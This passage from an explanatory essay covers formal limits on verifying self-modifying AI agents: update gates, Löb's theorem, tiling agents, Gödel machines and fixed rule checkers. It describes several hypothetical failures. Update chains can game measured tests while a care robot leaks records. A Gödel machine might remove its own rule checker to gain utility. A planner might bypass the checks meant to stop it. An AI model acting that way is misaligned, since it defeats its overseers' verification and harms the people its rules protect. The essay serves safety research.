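How much capability designers give up depends on which part of the agent they restrict. Strictly speaking, every physical computer is already in a decidable class because its memory is finite, but this doesn't help a verifier, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

Some programming languages accept only programs that are certain to stop. An agent written in one loses little, since a robot has to act by a deadline anyway. It can't contain a complete interpreter for its own language, but it can still simulate other programs for a fixed number of steps. But as the railway example shows, a program's behavior can be undecidable even if the program always stops. The agents that Dennis, Fisher and their collaborators verified are much more restricted: they have a limited set of yes-or-no beliefs and a few options to rank. No one could build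 a general-purpose assistant entirely in that style, and to this extent Alfonseca and colleagues are right.

If designers restrict only the check and leave the planner free, the planner can be as capable as they like. The drawback is that the check will refuse some good actions because it can't establish that they are permitted. A check that enforces a spending limit would refuse almost no good actions. For a rule against helping anyone make a poison, a check simple enough to verify would probably also block a lot of ordinary chemistry.

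### Gates for agents that update themselves

A self-modifying agent needs a check on new versions of itself as well as on its actions. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automatic gate that receives the code of the current agent p and a proposed replacement q, and must always finish with "accept" or "reject". The gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. They prove that no gate can be both sound and complete.

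Suppose that the better agent is one that outputs 1 on a certain input, and that the current agent p outputs 0. The proof constructs this candidate:

    q: run the gate on (p, q)
       if it accepts, output 0
       if it rejects, output 1

Stephen Kleene proved that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts q, it has accepted a program no better than p, and if it rejects q, it has rejected an improvement.

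Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but they extend it to show that a gate that flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time can't exist either. They also show that no search program can always find an improvement when a list of proposals contains one, even if the program can read the code that generates the list. A Lean proof accompanies their main theorems.

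Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A gate that rejects every update is sound, and so is one that demands a correct proof of improvement. To guarantee that an agent never replaces itself with a disobedient version, designers need a gate that is sound with respect to obedience. If the gate is incomplete, it only rejects some good updates as well.

Moser and colleagues recover both properties by limiting the evaluation to a fixed amount of computing time and a finite number of proposals, so that the gate can try them all. The result holds only for the score measured within those limits. They construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one. For example, each new version of a care robot might pass one more privacy test while disclosing records in two more situations that the tests don't cover. This is a good reason not to treat a long record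 of accepted updates as evidence that the rule has survived.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose that the agent writes its own successor and must supply the proof itself. Let T be the formal theory in which it reasons, including at least basic arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". A sensible agent would seem to need some confidence in T, in the form □φ → φ: if T proves φ, then φ is true. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this confidence is almost never available:

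    if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ

So T can prove □φ → φ, the statement that φ is true if T proves it, only when T can already prove φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so if T proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

The proof uses three facts about provability. If T proves a statement, it also proves that it does so. If T proves "φ implies χ" and proves φ, it proves χ, and T can itself prove this fact. And T proves □φ → □□φ. The argument then runs:

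1. Gödel's way of coding sentences as numbers yields a sentence ψ for which T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. From this, T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. Since □ψ implies □□ψ, T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption T proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ.
5. By step 1, this is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
6. Steps 4 and 5 give φ.

For the care robot, let φ be "telling this visitor about the drugs is permitted". If the robot could prove that any action it can prove to be permitted really is permitted, it could prove that telling the visitor is permitted. It could prove the same about every other action.

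*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same problem, becoming inconsistent once they can express sentences that refer to themselves. It offers two replacement logics that avoid this. The problem does not affect the belief operator in the BDI proofs, because a model checker evaluates that operator by looking up an entry in the agent's data.

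### An agent that cannot trust its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out the consequences in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent takes an action a only if T proves a → G, where G is the goal. For the care robot, G might be "no unauthorised person ever learns the records". The agent is considering whether to build a successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule, so it tries to prove that building the successor would achieve G:

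1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves b → G.
2. So if the successor takes b, then □(b → G).
3. To conclude that b really leads to G, the agent needs □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves b → G.

The agent can't list the successor's future actions and prove each one safe, because people build a more capable successor to find actions its predecessor couldn't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that the agent establish trust without predicting exactly what the successor will do, which they call the Vingean principle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as part of the broader problem of how an agent can delegate to something more intelligent than itself.

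An agent that can't prove its successor is safe doesn't build the successor. The obstacle therefore stops the agent from improving but doesn't make it disobey the rule. Disobedience becomes a risk if designers find this too restrictive and let the agent act on something weaker than a proof.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't help, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of at most k steps once k is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies this version to a game where its effect is welcome. Two copies of a program play, and each cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that the other will. The theorem guarantees that both searches succeed, even though each copy's decision depends on the other's.

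### Weaker successors and parametric trust

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the assumption that everything Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄, because T₅ assumes that whatever T₄ proves is true. Self-improvement is supposed to produce more capable successors, but here each successor can prove less than its predecessor, and after five generations the agent can build no more.

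The decline is avoidable. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive strength.

One of these constructions relies on parametric trust. The theory contains a symbol k, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and this assumption:

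    if k > 0 and T proves φ(k), then φ(k − 1)

The agent acts only if it can prove that nothing forbidden will happen in the next k steps. Its successor follows the same rule. From the successor's proof, the agent can conclude that nothing forbidden will happen for k − 1 steps after the successor takes over. The agent has checked the current step itself, so its own proof covers all k steps. Every generation can therefore use the same theory. Since k can be any number, an outside observer can conclude that no forbidden act will ever happen.

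This works for prohibitions because they divide into steps. It doesn't work for a duty without a deadline, such as notifying a nurse eventually, because there is no number to count down. Full trust in successors would cause a different problem with such duties, because each agent could leave the task to its successor and nobody would ever notify the nurse.

### Trust with probabilities

Another response is to replace proof with probability. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a way for an agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction, as long as it doesn't claim to know them exactly, though no real computer could carry out this reasoning in full.

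Demski and colleagues prove several results about agents that maximise expected utility. They say an agent "trusts" its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. If such an agent chooses its responses to all possible observations in one enormous calculation, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent has settled everything beforehand and so never has to trust a later decision.

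Demski and colleagues' strongest theorem covers an agent that decides one observation at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same decision rule. This satisfies the Vingean principle, but the assumptions are severe. A self-modification may change only one response and may not set off further modifications. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it is, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption by allowing an error ε in the estimate, but the agent might then prefer some self-modification by up to ε. This possibility goes away only if the error shrinks to zero for all available modifications together as the agent learns.

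Even under their assumptions, these theorems don't guarantee obedience. They show that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to change itself, but it could still drop a rule if it were indifferent between keeping and dropping it. They also apply equally to agents with good and bad goals. And even a small risk of losing the rule at each rewrite accumulates. If that risk were 0.1%, the rule would have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites.

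### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-rewriting agent based on proof ten years before the work on tiling agents. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One interacts with the world, using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment, and a utility function that accounts for the resources computation uses. When the searcher proves that an immediate rewrite would yield more utility than leaving the code alone, the machine carries out the rewrite. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

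Schmidhuber proves that each such rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. The alternative, leaving the code alone, includes the option of continuing the search and finding a better rewrite later, so a proof that rewriting now is better accounts for those later rewrites.

The machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Schmidhuber accepts this limit because people can't do much with unprovable improvements either. But Löb's theorem makes more improvements unprovable than one might expect. If a new version will also act on proofs, the machine has to reason about whether those proofs will be right, and it faces the same obstacle as any other agent that relies on one theory. Improvements that leave the proof searcher alone, such as a faster way to sort data, are much easier to justify.

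A Gödel machine also provides no special protection for ethical rules. It maximises utility, so it would remove its own rule checker if it could prove that doing so would increase utility. The rule survives only as long as the utility function gives the machine nothing to gain by breaking it. The proofs also depend on the environment axioms, so Hibbard's objection about assumed probabilities applies to all of them except those in pure mathematics.

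Current self-improving systems have mostly stopped requiring proof. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues approximate the idea with coding agents that edit their own code. They found that an agent's score on programming benchmarks is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. Their method may well find better agents, but it offers no guarantee about any of them.

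### When a fixed checker avoids the obstacle

The theorem about mediated actions suggests a simpler arrangement, in which the agent can rewrite its planner freely but cannot change the check, the rules or the route to the motors. The designers' proof about the check then covers every future planner, so the agent never has to prove that its successor is trustworthy. *Paradoxes of rational agency* reaches a similar solution by letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

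Löb's theorem doesn't block this proof if the check is an ordinary program that always finishes, such as one that compares options by a ranking. Its correctness depends on how it compares options, not on whether T is trustworthy, so T can prove it. The theorem is an obstacle if the check is a theorem prover that approves whatever T proves permitted, as Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2006. Showing that this check is sound requires showing that T's conclusions about what is permitted are true, which the agent generally can't do within T. People can do it from outside, by reasoning in a stronger theory or by accepting T's axioms as true, and they need to do it only once.

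Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every new planner whether it will try to bypass the check. Designers avoid this problem by building the system so that no planner, whatever its code, can reach the motors directly. If the agent builds a second robot, that robot's motors need the same protection.

An agent whose ethical theory is fixed can't improve its own ethical reasoning. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) counts a theory that stays fixed after deployment as an advantage of symbolic methods, because it allows verification in advance. For a care robot this seems right, since people can update the rules when they find a mistake. An agent much more capable than its overseers might find harmful actions that the people who wrote the rules never anticipated. It could take those actions while still obeying the rules, so the theorem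 would still be true.

### What cheaper proofs would change

Many proofs that are possible in principle have been too laborious to attempt. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C meets its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Nobody would re-verify a care robot after every update if it took that much work each time.

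AI can now do part of this work. In *interwhen*, a language model writes the Lean proof for its own checking program. Ammann expects AI to do most of the work of finding proofs in the future.

Proofs about software tend to involve many routine cases rather than deep ideas, which should suit AI. But a team that verifies a new robot has to write the specification first and usually has no earlier proof to work from.

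Making proofs easier to produce would help most with updates. If every new version of a check came with its own proof, designers could improve the check frequently without losing the guarantee. A gate that accepts only proven updates would also reject fewer good ones, because AI would find more of the proofs that exist. Engineers could replace some exhaustive searches, such as those for the Asimov robot, with general theorems. They wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, since a small and well-tested program can check it.

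Making proofs easier to find would not change the limits from logic. Rice's theorem holds however fast the computer is, and Löb's theorem concerns which proofs exist, not how hard they are to find. When a search for a proof fails, engineers still may not know whether the statement is false, unprovable, or harder to prove than they expected. Easier proofs also can't establish whether a hospital has written down the right rule, or whether the person in the nurse's uniform is a nurse.
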